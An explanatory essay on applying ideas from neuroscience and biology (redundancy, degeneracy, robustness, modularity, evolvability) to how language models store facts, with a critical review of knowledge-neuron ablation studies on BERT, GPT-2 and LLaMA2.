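# Redundancy, robustness, modularity and evolvability: cognitive-science analogies for how neural networks organise knowledge, and their limits

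## The four ideas and the networks they were applied to

Redundancy, robustness, modularity and evolvability are ideas from the study of brains and living organisms. Researchers who study artificial neural networks have borrowed them to describe how a language model, a program that predicts the next word of a text, organises what it learned in training. The underlying question is whether a model's knowledge of a fact is in one place, in several, or everywhere. Here, "knowing" a fact means only that the model reliably completes a prompt such as "The capital of France is" with the right word.

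### Where the ideas come from

In the 1920s the American psychologist Karl Lashley tested whether each region of the brain has its own function. Gruevska (2022), in *Analysis and/or Interpretation in Neurophysiology?*, describes how Lashley ran healthy rats and rats with damaged cortex through mazes and compared how well they learned. Their learning depended heavily on how much cortex was damaged and little on where. Liggieri (2026), in *The Influence of “Background Theories”*, recounts that Lashley drew two principles from this in a 1929 book. Under "equipotentiality", any area of the cortex can serve learning and memory as well as any other. Under "mass action", learning suffers in proportion to the amount of tissue lost, wherever the loss occurs. By 1950, after 33 years of such work, Lashley's claim was somewhat narrower. According to *Fifty years since Lashley's In search of the Engram*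 (2001), he held that memories have no precise location but are spread out within functional areas of the cortex.

The Dutch physiologist Frederik Buytendijk repeated Lashley's maze experiments in 1931 and doubted that maze scores could support any claims about intelligence. A simpler problem is that a rat can find its way by sight, smell or touch, so damage almost anywhere in the brain might impair its performance even if each region had its own function. Lashley's result therefore has several possible explanations, and the borrowed ideas are useful mainly for distinguishing them.

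Redundancy means that several identical or interchangeable parts do the same job. A person has two kidneys, for example, and can live with only one. Degeneracy means that structurally different parts can do the same job in some conditions and different jobs in others. Edelman and Gally (2001), in *Degeneracy and complexity in biological systems*, argued that this property occurs throughout biology, from genes to populations. The term was already used for the genetic code, in which several different three-letter stretches of DNA stand for the same amino acid. Bernard (2023), in *Brain’s Best Kept Secret*, describes two simulated versions of a small circuit of nerve cells that drives a rhythm in the crustacean stomach. The two versions produce almost the same rhythm with very different ion channels and synapses, so a drug that blocks one type of channel could disrupt one version and leave the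 other unaffected.

If the cortex of Lashley's rats were redundant, its regions would be interchangeable in every task. A rat with a degenerate cortex might lose a region and still run the maze, but fail at something else. *Degeneracy and natural selection*, on the website How Emotions Are Made, argues that Lashley observed degeneracy and mistook it for the equivalence of all neurons. Maze scores alone cannot settle this because they cover only one kind of task.

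Robustness means that a system keeps working when something disturbs its parts or its inputs. Lashley's rats coped with losing parts of their brains. The stomach circuit has to cope with warming water, and Bernard reports that its rhythm holds steady in some animals but not in others. A system can be robust to the loss of parts but fragile to changes in its surroundings, or the reverse.

When performance does fall, it may fall gradually as damage increases. Psychologists call this graceful degradation, and mass action is an example of it. In 1986 the psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland and their colleagues, the "connectionists", offered an explanation in *Parallel Distributed Processing*, a two-volume work on networks of simple units. In a distributed representation, a pattern of activity across many units represents each item, and each unit takes part in the patterns for many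 items. Destroying a few units therefore blurs many memories slightly without erasing any. This explanation, published three decades before the first transformer, is the "everywhere" answer applied to artificial networks.

Modularity is closer to the "one place" answer. A modular system divides into parts that do separate jobs, and one part can be damaged or changed separately from the rest. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the social scientist Herbert Simon made a version of this idea exact, using the example of a building with perfect insulation in its outer walls, good insulation between rooms, and poor insulation between the cubicles inside each room. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, those in the same room reach about the same temperature within hours, while the rooms take days to level out. In a table of the heat-flow rates between every pair of cubicles,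 grouped by room, the large numbers form square blocks, one for each room, and all the other numbers are zero or small. Simon called such a system nearly decomposable. Over a short time each block behaves almost independently of the others, and over a long time it depends on them only in aggregate, so one thermometer per room is enough. Simon added that evolution should reach such systems faster, because it can build them from stable subassemblies.

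The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave psychology its best-known account of modules in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). A Fodor module handles one kind of input and cannot use what the rest of the mind knows. For example, two equal lines in an optical illusion still look unequal to someone who has just measured them. Fodor argued that perception and language are modular but general reasoning is not, so even this strong version of the idea does not predict that everything in a mind has its own module.

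The standard evidence for modules is a double dissociation, in which damage to one part impairs task A but spares task B, and damage to another part does the reverse. The first result alone would not be enough, because A might be the harder task and suffer first from any damage. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) review how methods from brain research can be applied to artificial networks, and cite studies of people with brain damage that separate language from reasoning, arithmetic and navigation.

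Evolvability is the capacity of a system to produce useful new variants through small changes. Kirschner and Gerhart (1998), in *Evolvability*, defined it for organisms as the capacity to generate heritable variation in bodies and behaviour. They wanted to explain how animals have diversified enormously while the core machinery of their cells has stayed largely the same. Reflections on Papers Past's *Revisiting Kirschner & Gerhart 1998* (2025) lists the four properties to which they attributed this: versatile proteins, weak links between regulatory signals and the processes they control, exploratory mechanisms, and division into compartments. For example, exploratory mechanisms let nerves and blood vessels grow outwards and settle wherever they find tissue to serve, so a mutation that lengthens a limb needs no matching mutations in them. The animal survives the change, and natural selection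 can then act on it. Robustness and evolvability support each other in this account, and Whitacre (2010), in *Degeneracy*, proposed that degeneracy connects them.

Evolvability comes from biology, as does much of the work on degeneracy, but machine-learning papers may credit cognitive science. *Cracking Factual Knowledge* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2024) describes the degeneracy research behind its study of two language models, GPT-2 and LLaMA2, as cognitive science, although the works it cites include the biology papers by Edelman and Gally and by Whitacre. An earlier paper on the same phenomenon, *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (2023), referred more accurately to biological systems.

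Chen and colleagues use "evolvability" and "robustness" differently from the biologists. For Kirschner and Gerhart, evolvability concerns variation that offspring inherit. For Chen and colleagues, it is the ability of one trained model to learn new facts, with no offspring and no selection. They test robustness by adding, replacing or deleting pieces of a question. This disturbs the model's input, so it reveals little about what happens when parts of the model fail. Both properties are reasonable to study, but evidence for the biological claims does not automatically support claims about these versions of them.

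### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, meaning a list of numbers (768 of them in the smallest GPT-2, 4,096 in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA2). The vector passes through a stack of layers, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. This running vector is the residual stream. With x for the stream at one token, a typical layer performs two steps:

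x ← x + A(N(x))

x ← x + M(N(x))

Here A is attention, M is the feed-forward block, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron), and N is normalisation, which rescales the vector to a standard size before it enters a block. The weight of any one contribution in the next block's input therefore depends on how much all the others have added.

Attention consists of several heads that work side by side, each of which moves information from earlier tokens to the current one. Some heads follow grammatical relations, for example, and others continue a pattern that has appeared before. The MLP contains thousands of units, the MLP neurons. Each neuron compares the incoming vector with a set of weights (its "key") and, if the match is good, adds another set of weights (its "value") to the stream. In the simplest version,

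M(x) = f(k₁·x)v₁ + f(k₂·x)v₂ + …

where k is a key, v a value, and f a function that suppresses weak matches. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, take such key–value pairs as a candidate building block for the recall of facts. A key might respond to "France", and its value might then raise the scores of words that go with France, "Paris" among them.

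All components in this design write to the same stream, and every later layer can read the whole of it, so nothing corresponds to the walls in Simon's building. If a transformer has modules, they formed during training.

Training works by gradient descent. For each weight, a program calculates how a tiny change would alter the error in predicting the next token. It then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on new data.

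A feature is any property that a network's activity tracks, such as whether a text concerns France. A network can represent more features than it has neurons by letting features share neurons, which is called superposition. A single neuron may then respond to several unrelated things, which makes it harder to find a fact by searching MLP neurons one at a time, though they look like the natural place to search. The feature is a direction in the network's activity that runs across many neurons, and a set of such directions forms a subspace. Researchers also look for circuits, which are subsets of the network's components and connections that reproduce a given behaviour.

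Researchers use ablation to see which parts of a network matter. They remove or replace the activity of one part and observe what changes. Ablation is the counterpart of a brain lesion, but it gives researchers more options. They can replace the original activity with zeros, the average activity over many inputs, added random noise, or activity copied from a different input (He et al.).

### What an analogy must supply

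Simon began the 1962 paper by warning that analogies can mislead if the similarity is superficial. An analogy between brains and transformers can yield a prediction only if each part of one has a counterpart in the other, the corresponding parts have the same causal relations, and a measurement could contradict the prediction.

The shared word "neuron" does not settle what the counterpart is. An artificial neuron computes a weighted sum and applies a simple function to it, whereas a living one is a cell with a rich chemistry and distinct working parts. Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, argue that a few biological constraints, such as limited energy and firing rates that cannot fall below zero, are what give single brain cells readable roles. The residual stream is under no such pressure. In a model like LLaMA2 one could rotate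 the entire vector, adjust the weights to match, and get the same output, so a single number in the stream has no special standing. (MLP neurons are a better candidate, because f acts on each of them separately.)

Neuroscientists first credited individual selective cells with recognising objects, and took decades to become cautious about this as they found that many cells carry the information jointly. In the prefrontal cortex, they could still decode which task an animal was doing after excluding the selective cells. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, show that research on artificial vision networks followed much the same sequence, and advise treating the choice of unit of analysis as a hypothesis.

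Even a good biological counterpart may respond differently from a neural network when part of it is disabled. Briefly silencing a certain song region in a zebra finch disrupts singing at once, but after permanent damage to the same region, the bird has time to adjust and recovers. When part of a transformer is ablated, the remaining weights stay fixed, so any compensation has to come from mechanisms it already had.

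The causes of structure differ too. He and colleagues suggest that if the brain learns by more local rules than gradient descent, those rules may produce more modular structure. Functions would then be harder to localise in artificial networks than in brains. Evolvability is the weakest analogy of the four, because evolution selects among many variants with inherited traits, whereas gradient descent adjusts one network directly. Vilas and colleagues caution that ideas about biological evolution do not extend easily to artificial systems, and leave adapting them to future work.

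On measurement, Vilas and colleagues ask researchers to run "severe tests", which have a high chance of exposing a wrong hypothesis, and to check that a prediction would not hold equally well for an untrained network. In their example, later work showed that locating factual information in the middle MLP layers of a GPT model does not guarantee a successful edit there. The earlier finding that those layers carry factual information had seemed to imply that they were the place to edit a fact.

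Probing carries a similar risk. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read a piece of information from a network's activity, and *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as essentially the same as a method long used in brain imaging. In mice, such classifiers can recover many types of information from populations of neurons all over the brain, whether or not the animal uses the information there. Recovering a fact from every layer of a transformer would likewise be poor evidence that the model stores it throughout the network.

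Applied to a fact in a transformer, each idea makes a prediction that can fail.

| Idea | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | Removing any one of several components leaves the answer intact; removing all of them destroys it | Removing one component is enough to destroy the answer |
| Degeneracy | Several unlike components can each supply the answer, but removing them harms different other abilities | The components are interchangeable on every task |
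| Robustness | The answer survives damage to components, or a misspelt question | Slight damage, or a single typing error, changes the answer |
| Modularity | One removal harms this kind of fact and spares another kind; a different removal does the reverse | Every removal that harms one kind harms the other as much |
| Evolvability | A little fine-tuning adds new facts and keeps the old ones | New facts need large changes, or erase old ones |

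Several of these predictions require more than one removal, and an experiment on mice shows why. While a mouse waits to make a movement, neurons in a motor area on both sides of its brain hold the plan. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity was disrupted but quickly recovered. When they silenced both sides, the activity did not recover before the wait was over. Hu and colleagues interpret this as evidence of two partly redundant modules, each able to maintain the plan and restore the other. Silencing only one side would have shown that the plan survives, but not what preserved it.

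## Redundancy and degeneracy: definitions and measurement

The mouse experiment showed that either side of the brain can preserve the plan, but not whether the two sides are copies of each other (redundancy) or differ in what else they do (degeneracy). Tononi, Sporns and Edelman (1999), in *Measures of degeneracy and redundancy in biological networks*, tied this distinction to structure. Elements that are built differently may perform the same function in one context but produce different outputs in another.

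The genetic code is a small-scale example of degeneracy, and Edelman and Gally cite it as a familiar case alongside the immune system. The DNA triplets CTT and TTA both stand for the amino acid leucine, so swapping one for the other leaves the protein unchanged. But if a mutation changes the middle letter to A, CTT becomes CAT, which stands for a different amino acid, while TTA becomes TAA, which ends the protein early. The triplets have the same function but respond differently to the same mutation. A second copy of the whole gene would be redundant instead, because the same mutation would have the same effect on either copy.

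The definition needs a rule for what counts as a different structure. Paclet and Duprat (2026), in *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy*, point out that no two groups of motor neurons are identical, so on a strict reading almost everything in a nervous system differs structurally from everything else. They also discuss an example from a review by Albantakis and colleagues, in which one neuron receives four inputs. If each input can make the neuron fire by itself, Albantakis and colleagues call the inputs redundant. If the inputs are weaker and unequal, so that only certain combinations make it fire, they call those combinations degenerate. The two cases differ only in the strengths of the synapses, so the distinction holds only if synaptic strength counts as part of the structure.

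Transformers pose the same problem. All the MLP neurons in a layer have the same form and differ only in their weights, so they are all copies of one another unless weights count as structure, in which case hardly any are. The terminology is also confusing. *Degeneracy measures in biologically plausible random Boolean networks* (Kocaoglu and Alexander, 2022) lists "functional redundancy" and "distributed robustness" among the other names for degeneracy. Tononi and colleagues avoided the question of what counts as structure by measuring how elements affect a chosen output.

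### The two measures

Both measures use mutual information, which is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Let I(S;O) be the information that a group of units S carries about the output O, and let X be all n units together. Redundancy is what the units carry individually, added up, minus what they carry together:

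R = I(X₁;O) + I(X₂;O) + … + I(Xₙ;O) − I(X;O)

If two units carry the same bit, the sum counts it twice and R is 1.

Degeneracy looks at groups of every size. If information grew in proportion to the size of the group, k units out of n would carry k/n of the total. D adds up how far the actual averages lie above that line:

D = sum over k from 1 to n of [average I(S;O) for groups of k units − (k/n) × I(X;O)]

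Three small systems show how the measures behave. Each has three binary units and an output that records the state of all three. For now the calculation uses ordinary mutual information, although the 1999 paper uses a version that involves disturbing the units. In the first system, all three units are copies of a single random bit. In the second, two units hold independent random bits and the third holds their parity, which is 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they match. In the third, all three units hold independent random bits.

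| System | Bits in one unit | Bits in any two | Bits in all three | R | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three copies | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Two bits and their parity | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Three independent bits | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

For the copies, R is 3 − 1 = 2, and D is (1 − 1/3) + (1 − 2/3) + (1 − 1) = 1. For the parity system, R is 3 − 2 = 1, and D is (1 − 2/3) + (2 − 4/3) + (2 − 2) = 1. The independent bits lie on the line at every size, so both measures are zero.

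The parity system can lose any one unit without losing information, because any two of its units determine the third. If the unit with the first bit fails, for example, that bit can be recovered from the second bit and the parity. The system carries two bits, twice as much as the copies, but the copies can lose two units and still keep their one bit. With three independent bits, losing any unit means permanently losing the bit it carried.

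D is nevertheless the same for the copies and the parity system, because the distances above the line add up to the same total. Single copies lie 2/3 of a bit above the line and pairs of copies 1/3, while in the parity system single units lie 1/3 above it and pairs 2/3. R differs between the two systems. So does the overlap within pairs, which is one bit for two copies and zero for two units of the parity system.

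This tie seems to conflict with the 1999 paper, according to which fully redundant systems score low on degeneracy. Paclet and Duprat add that the terms of the formula cancel entirely in such a system. Under ordinary mutual information, however, n exact copies of one bit have a D of (n − 1)/2, which is above zero for two or more copies. That score is low only compared with what a larger system could achieve. If each unit carries one bit, and any m of n units are independent of one another and together determine the rest, D is m(n − m)/2. With three units, m = 1 (the copies) and m = 2 (the parity system) give the same score. With ten units, copies score 4.5, but a system in which any five units determine the rest scores 12.5. The error-correcting codes on compact discs work on this principle. Degeneracy is thus highest somewhere between complete independence and complete duplication. Whitacre's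 *Degeneracy* reports a similar pattern in the neural network models of Tononi and colleagues. The models' complexity, a measure of how far a system is both specialised and integrated, was low when neurons fired independently or all together, and it rose along with degeneracy.

Ordinary mutual information is also limited because it is symmetric. It shows that a unit and the output vary together, but not which one drives the other or whether something else drives both. Tononi and colleagues therefore injected random noise into each group of units in turn and measured how much information the disturbed group carried about the output. Any relationship that remains must run from the group to the output.

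This can change the result completely. Suppose the output is now a majority vote of the three copies. Noise in one copy never changes the output, because the other two outvote it, so each unit scores zero on its own. Noise in all three fully determines the output, which gives one bit. R is then 0 − 1 = −1, even though the system is made entirely of copies. This happens because R measures redundancy minus synergy, as Paclet and Duprat warn. Synergy is information that appears only when several units are taken together. A value of zero can therefore mean that neither is present or that they offset each other.

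Calculating D also takes a lot of computation because it averages over every possible group. An illustration in the Kocaoglu and Alexander study shows a ten-node network with five output nodes and noise entering groups of two or seven. Ten nodes form 1,023 groups, while the 144 attention heads in the smallest GPT-2 form more than 10⁴³, even without MLP neurons. In a transformer, researchers can at best sample the groups, or pick a few and ablate them.

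### Why one lesion is not enough

Ablating one part at a time can miss a part's role in a task if another part can take over, a problem that brain researchers had already identified. *Degeneracy and cognitive anatomy* (Price and Friston, 2002) considers tasks that a person can complete in more than one way. Suppose regions A and B can each support reading aloud. A patient with damage to only A reads normally, and so does a patient with damage to only B, so each case taken alone suggests that the damaged region is not involved in reading. Scanning healthy people does not resolve this if both regions are active, because the scan cannot show that one of them would have been enough.

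Their solution was to alternate between the two methods, scanning both healthy people and patients and studying what the patients can no longer do. For example, a scan of someone who has lost region A but can still read may suggest that region B supports reading, and studying a patient who has lost both can then confirm this. Brain researchers have to wait for such a patient. Researchers studying a neural network can remove both parts themselves, but they have to work out which parts to remove together. The 144 heads of the smallest GPT-2 form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples, and if three heads can each do the job alone, removing any two still leaves one that can do it. It therefore helps to look for components whose activity changes after the first removal.

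The arrangement of the alternative systems also affects what a researcher sees. Noppeney, Friston and Price (2004), in *Degenerate neuronal systems sustaining cognitive functions*, described several possibilities. Two systems in the same brain may both be active during a task, or one may remain latent. A latent system would not show up in a scan of a healthy person and might become visible only after damage to the other. Alternatively, each person may have only one system, which differs between people. The same lesion would then disable some people and leave others unharmed, although neither group would have a spare system.

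Averaging over people in this last situation can produce a description that fits nobody. Bernard makes a related point about neuroscience in general. As Paclet and Duprat summarise it, researchers often write y = f(x), as if one function held for every brain, when each individual i has its own function, y = fᵢ(x). For artificial networks, the individuals would be separately trained models. If two of them use different mechanisms for the same task, that is no evidence that either contains a backup.

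### A competing definition

Sajid, Parr and colleagues (2020), in *Degeneracy and Redundancy in Active Inference*, use both words for something else. They treat the brain as a statistical model of whatever causes its sensations. It starts with beliefs P about the possible causes s and, after observing something, updates them to Q. Their definitions are averages over the updated beliefs:

degeneracy = average of −ln Q(s)

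redundancy = average of ln Q(s) − ln P(s)

Degeneracy is thus the uncertainty that remains after the observation, and redundancy is how much the beliefs changed. In an example from Sajid and colleagues, someone infers how a cup was lifted. If the left and right hands are equally likely, the degeneracy is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms). They treat redundancy as an inefficiency, like using both hands when one would do. For Tononi and colleagues, redundancy is an overlap, which may be what allows a system to survive damage.

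The two approaches differ most clearly when a network is damaged. Sajid and colleagues simulated a subject repeating words, then removed connections representing those within brain regions, between regions, or both. In the version without superfluous connections, degeneracy was 1.34 nats before damage. It rose to 2.99 after the within-region lesion, 1.56 after the between-region lesion and 4.30 after both. The damaged subject was less certain, and uncertainty counts as degeneracy under this definition. Damaging a network can therefore raise its score, so the measure is a poor guide to which parts can replace others.

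In the same simulation, free energy, which penalises beliefs that are inaccurate or that have to change a lot, rose by 1.0 nats after the within-region lesion, 14.5 after the between-region lesion and 18.1 after both. The combined damage exceeded the sum of the separate effects, even though the between-region lesion was severe by itself. A greater-than-additive effect therefore does not prove that the damaged parts could substitute for each other.

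### What degeneracy predicts for a network

If a network has degenerate components, removing one of the alternatives should have little effect, removing all of them should have a large effect, and the alternatives should behave differently from one another in new contexts. Copies would also pass the first two tests, so only the third can distinguish degeneracy from redundancy.

Even the ablation tests can mislead if they record only whether an answer is right. A language model gives each possible next token a score, and the highest score wins. Suppose "Paris" leads its nearest rival by 5 points, and two components each contribute 3 points to that lead. Removing one leaves a lead of 2, so the answer is still right. Removing both puts "Paris" 1 point behind. The components add their contributions and neither takes over from the other, but a test that records only right or wrong answers makes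 them look like backups. Measuring the lead distinguishes the two cases. Here it falls by 3 points when either component is removed and by 6 when both are, whereas with true backups it would hardly change until both were gone. A joint ablation also needs a comparison with equally large groups of randomly chosen components, since removing enough of any network will disrupt it.

Paclet and Duprat's clearest example of testing mechanisms in new contexts comes from work by Powell and colleagues on the crab's gastric mill, a circuit that drives chewing movements in the stomach. Experimenters can start its rhythm either by stimulating a particular neuron or by applying a peptide. The two rhythms are comparable but rely on different neurons and mechanisms. A hormone affected the rhythms differently, even though it acted on the same electrical current in the same neuron in both cases. Input from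 a sensory nerve affected them alike. The hormone's effects show that the two mechanisms are degenerate, but a test using only the sensory input would have made the mechanisms appear interchangeable. Paclet and Duprat conclude that degeneracy always depends on the system, the output and the disturbance in question.

The choice of output matters just as much. Paclet and Duprat describe a simulated spinal circuit of 12 neurons that moves an elbow joint. Without feedback from the tendons, the circuit could still produce smooth movements, though they were slower and covered a smaller range, but it never produced the three-burst pattern of muscle activity that accompanies fast movements. A researcher who checked only for smooth movement might have concluded that the tendon feedback was unnecessary. Similarly, researchers long thought that cutting the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that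 joins the two halves of the brain, had no effect on behaviour, until tests on one half at a time revealed deficits.

Suppose two components of a language model can each supply "Paris" after "The capital of France is". To tell degeneracy from redundancy, researchers can remove each component separately and test the model on other tasks, such as the same question in another language or a question about the French government. If the two removals harm different tasks, the components are degenerate. If the removals harm the same tasks or none, the components may be copies, though untested tasks could still reveal a difference.

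Finding many alternatives does not replace this test. Prinz and colleagues simulated about twenty million versions of another crustacean stomach circuit, and about two percent, or roughly 400,000, met all fifteen criteria for a realistic rhythm. Each version was simulated under only one condition, so the count could not show which would diverge under another. A count of "degenerate knowledge neurons" or of interchangeable circuits in a language model has the same limitation until someone tests them on prompts other than those used to find them.

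## Whether a language model stores a fact in several places

According to the knowledge-neuron thesis, a language model recalls each fact through a handful of MLP neurons, which researchers can find, switch off or rewrite. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) introduced the idea in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, a study of BERT, a transformer that fills in blanks in a text instead of continuing it. The thesis is close to the claim that each fact is stored in one place. The claim that a fact is stored in several places developed from the thesis and relies on the same method for finding the neurons.

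### How attribution picks the neurons for a fact

The version of BERT that Dai and colleagues studied has 12 layers with 3,072 MLP neurons each, or 36,864 in total. They gave it prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is __" and looked for neurons that raise the probability of "Dublin". Let a be a neuron's normal activity on the prompt. Let P(z) be the probability of the right answer when the neuron's activity is fixed at z and the rest of the model runs as usual. The neuron's attribution score is

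score = a × (average slope of P(z) as z goes from 0 to a)

The score as defined multiplies the average slope by the distance, which gives the total change. It therefore equals P(a) − P(0), the probability lost when that one neuron is switched off. Dai and colleagues approximated the average with 20 steps.

Attribution therefore has the same limitation as a study of single brain lesions. If two neurons can fully replace each other, both score zero and the search misses them.

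For each prompt, Dai and colleagues kept the neurons that scored above 20% of the highest score. They then compared different wordings of the same fact, about nine per relation (a type of fact, such as "capital of"), and kept the neurons that more than 70% of the wordings shared. They assumed that neurons found for only a few wordings had to do with grammar or word choice. They adjusted the 70% threshold until facts had between two and five neurons on average. The final average of 4.13 partly reflects these settings, so it is weak evidence that a fact occupies only about four neurons.

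Across 27,738 facts, pairs of facts with the same relation shared 1.23 of these neurons on average, while pairs with different relations shared only 0.09. Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activity raised it by 31%. Both operations had almost no effect when Dai and colleagues chose neurons only for their high activity. The neurons also responded to meaning to some extent. Those for Dublin as the capital of Ireland were strongly active for web sentences that stated this fact, and much less active for sentences that only mentioned Dublin and Ireland.

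Still, a drop of 29% leaves most of the answer's probability intact. Dai and colleagues also tried to change facts by rewriting what the knowledge neurons add to the residual stream. The model's answer changed in 48.5% of cases and became the intended new answer in 34.4%, compared with 4.7% and 0% for random neurons. The knowledge neurons influence the answer, but much of its support must come from other parts of the model.

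### Degenerate knowledge neurons

*Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* proposed in 2023 that some of a fact's knowledge neurons can stand in for one another. Its method first selects knowledge neurons for which suppressing any one alone hardly lowers the probability of the right answer. It then suppresses these neurons in pairs and keeps the pairs for which the probability falls by more than a chosen threshold. Testing pairs among n neurons takes about n² trials, whereas testing every subset would take about 2ⁿ.

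The paper calls these neurons degenerate rather than redundant because each may also help store other facts, but none of its experiments tests this.

In *Cracking Factual Knowledge*, Chen and colleagues replaced the pairs with groups of any size, which they call base degenerate components. A fact has a set of such components, B₁, B₂ and so on, that must meet two conditions:

P(all components active) ≈ P(only Bᵢ active), for every i

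P(no component active) ≪ P(only Bᵢ active), for every i

In other words, any one component is enough for the right answer, and without any of them the answer is lost.

Chen and colleagues formed the groups using a distance between knowledge neurons. For two neurons in adjacent layers, the distance is 1/|w|, where w is the weight of the connection between them, so strongly connected neurons are close together. For neurons in layers further apart, it is the length of the shortest path through other knowledge neurons. Two neurons in the same layer are infinitely far apart, although both can join the same group through a neuron in a neighbouring layer.

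The next step is to measure how long each group lasts as the distance threshold rises. Suppose the connection weights are 0.5 between neurons a and b, 0.4 between b and c, and 0.1 between b and d. The distances are then 2, 2.5 and 10. As the threshold rises, a and b join at 2, c joins them at 2.5, and d joins at 10. The group {a, b} therefore lasts for 0.5 and {a, b, c} for 7.5, so {a, b, c} is more stable. Chen and colleagues keep the groups that last more than half as long as the longest-lasting one, then discard any that give the right answer a probability below 0.3 when active.

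This distance fits a transformer poorly. No single weight connects two MLP neurons, because they interact through the residual stream. The closest thing to a connection weight is the match between one neuron's value and the other's key, but this ignores attention and normalisation. A neuron in layer 3 can affect layer 9 directly through the stream, but the definition only lets its signal pass through knowledge neurons in the layers between, and the distance is infinite if there are none. The groups may still be useful, depending on what happens when they are switched off.

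### Switching the components off

Chen and colleagues suppressed every combination of a fact's components in GPT-2 and LLaMA2-7b. In GPT-2, suppressing some components lowered the probability of the right answer by 9.3% on average, and suppressing all of them lowered it by 55.6%. For groups formed with k-means, a standard clustering method, the drops were 34.4% and 38.9%.

If the components contributed equally to the probability and their effects simply added up, suppressing some of them would lower it by roughly 28% on average, about half the drop from suppressing all of them. The actual drop is far smaller, as one would expect if the components were backups for one another.

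However, components that are not backups can produce the same pattern, because of how a model turns scores into probabilities. In the earlier example, "Paris" has a 5-point lead, and removing either of two components lowers that lead by 3 points. With only one rival, the probability of "Paris" is 1/(1 + e^(−lead)), which gives 99.3% with both components, 88.1% with one, and 26.9% with neither. Removing one component lowers the probability by 11% of its original value, and removing both lowers it by 73%. These percentages are much like those for GPT-2, even though neither component takes over from the other. Chen and colleagues report probabilities rather than scores, so their results can't show which explanation is correct.

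Their filter also selects for part of the result. A component enters the set only if the model gives the right answer a probability of at least 0.3 when that component is active, so it is unsurprising that the model still tends to give the right answer as long as one component remains. The large drop when all the components are off is stronger evidence, because the filter does not guarantee it. A fairer test would choose the components using some wordings of a fact and measure their effects using others.

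The neuron pairs from the 2023 method did badly in the same comparison. In GPT-2, suppressing one neuron of a pair raised the probability of the right answer by 0.8%, and suppressing both lowered it by only 0.9%. By this test, the model hardly needed these neurons, the first to be called degenerate, to produce the answer.

Chen and colleagues define the drop as a share of the original probability, so it cannot exceed 100%. However, their full results include a drop of 125.5% for sets of twelve components in LLaMA2. They also excluded facts with a change above 900, which the same formula could not produce.

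Even if the components can truly substitute for one another, they could be copies. Chen and colleagues describe them as structurally different because they vary in how many neurons they contain and how tightly those neurons are connected, but did not test whether removing each component harms a different set of other facts or tasks. The results are compatible with degeneracy, redundancy, or several components each contributing to one score.

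### Robustness, evolvability and complexity

Chen and colleagues also linked the degenerate neurons to three properties that biologists associate with degeneracy. In their robustness test, disturbing the question lowered the probability of the right answer more when they had suppressed the degenerate neurons than when they had suppressed ordinary knowledge neurons, random neurons or none. Doubling the activity or connection weights of the degenerate neurons corrected some answers that the disturbance had made wrong.

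Both results have a simpler explanation. Suppressing neurons that support "Paris" shrinks that answer's lead over the alternatives, so a smaller disturbance can change the model's answer. Doubling them makes "Paris" more likely whatever the question. A useful control would be to double the same neurons and ask for the capital of Germany. If the model then answered "Paris", the neurons would be promoting the word "Paris" rather than protecting a fact against typing errors.

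The second test of robustness was fact-checking. The program classifies a statement as true if the neurons' average attribution score is above a threshold. Chen and colleagues tested neurons chosen from other facts with the same relation and neurons chosen using the true answer to the question. The table gives the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of positive classifications that are correct) with recall (the share of positive cases found).

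| Method | GPT-2, same relation | GPT-2, true answer | LLaMA2, same relation | LLaMA2, true answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degenerate knowledge neurons | 0.508 | 0.667 | 0.502 | 0.682 |
| Ordinary knowledge neurons | 0.500 | 0.618 | 0.468 | 0.643 |
| Asking the model directly | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.036 | 0.036 |

The degenerate neurons score highest in every column, but in GPT-2 the margin is only 0.008 when the neurons come from other facts. The higher scores require knowing the true answer in advance, which would make the checker unnecessary. If true and false statements were equally common, a checker that always gave the positive verdict would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.667. The best F1 in the table, 0.682, is close to that, with a precision of 0.530 and a recall of 0.955. Asking the model directly scores so far below guessing that there is probably a problem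 with the prompt or the scoring.

Chen and colleagues tested evolvability, which here means learning updated facts, by fine-tuning the models on questions whose answers had changed, such as which variant of COVID-19 was dominant. The neurons whose weights changed most overlapped more with the degenerate neurons than with ordinary knowledge neurons or random ones. Some overlap is expected because attribution selects neurons by their effect on the answer's probability, and fine-tuning changes the weights that affect that probability.

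They then trained only the degenerate neurons and froze the rest. The models learned the new facts, including in other wordings, and kept more of their old knowledge than after ordinary fine-tuning. Training an equally large set of random neurons gave worse results, so the benefit did not come only from training a small part of the model, which generally limits how much else can change. This is probably the most useful of the findings, because it suggests that these neurons are a good place to make small updates, whether or not they are degenerate.

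The argument about complexity is much weaker. Chen and colleagues treat the model with more parameters as the more complex one, and assume that better performance on tasks using degenerate neurons indicates more degeneracy. LLaMA2 is larger than GPT-2 and, by their account, performs better, so they conclude that degeneracy increases with complexity. This rests on two models that differ in much more than size, and the second assumption takes the place of a measurement. (Complexity in this sense has little to do with the biological measure.)

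Their results do not consistently support the conclusion. When the neurons come from other facts with the same relation, GPT-2 is slightly better at fact-checking than LLaMA2. The suppression tests measure degeneracy more directly. The more degenerate a set is, the wider the gap should be between the drop when some of its components are turned off and the drop when all of them are.

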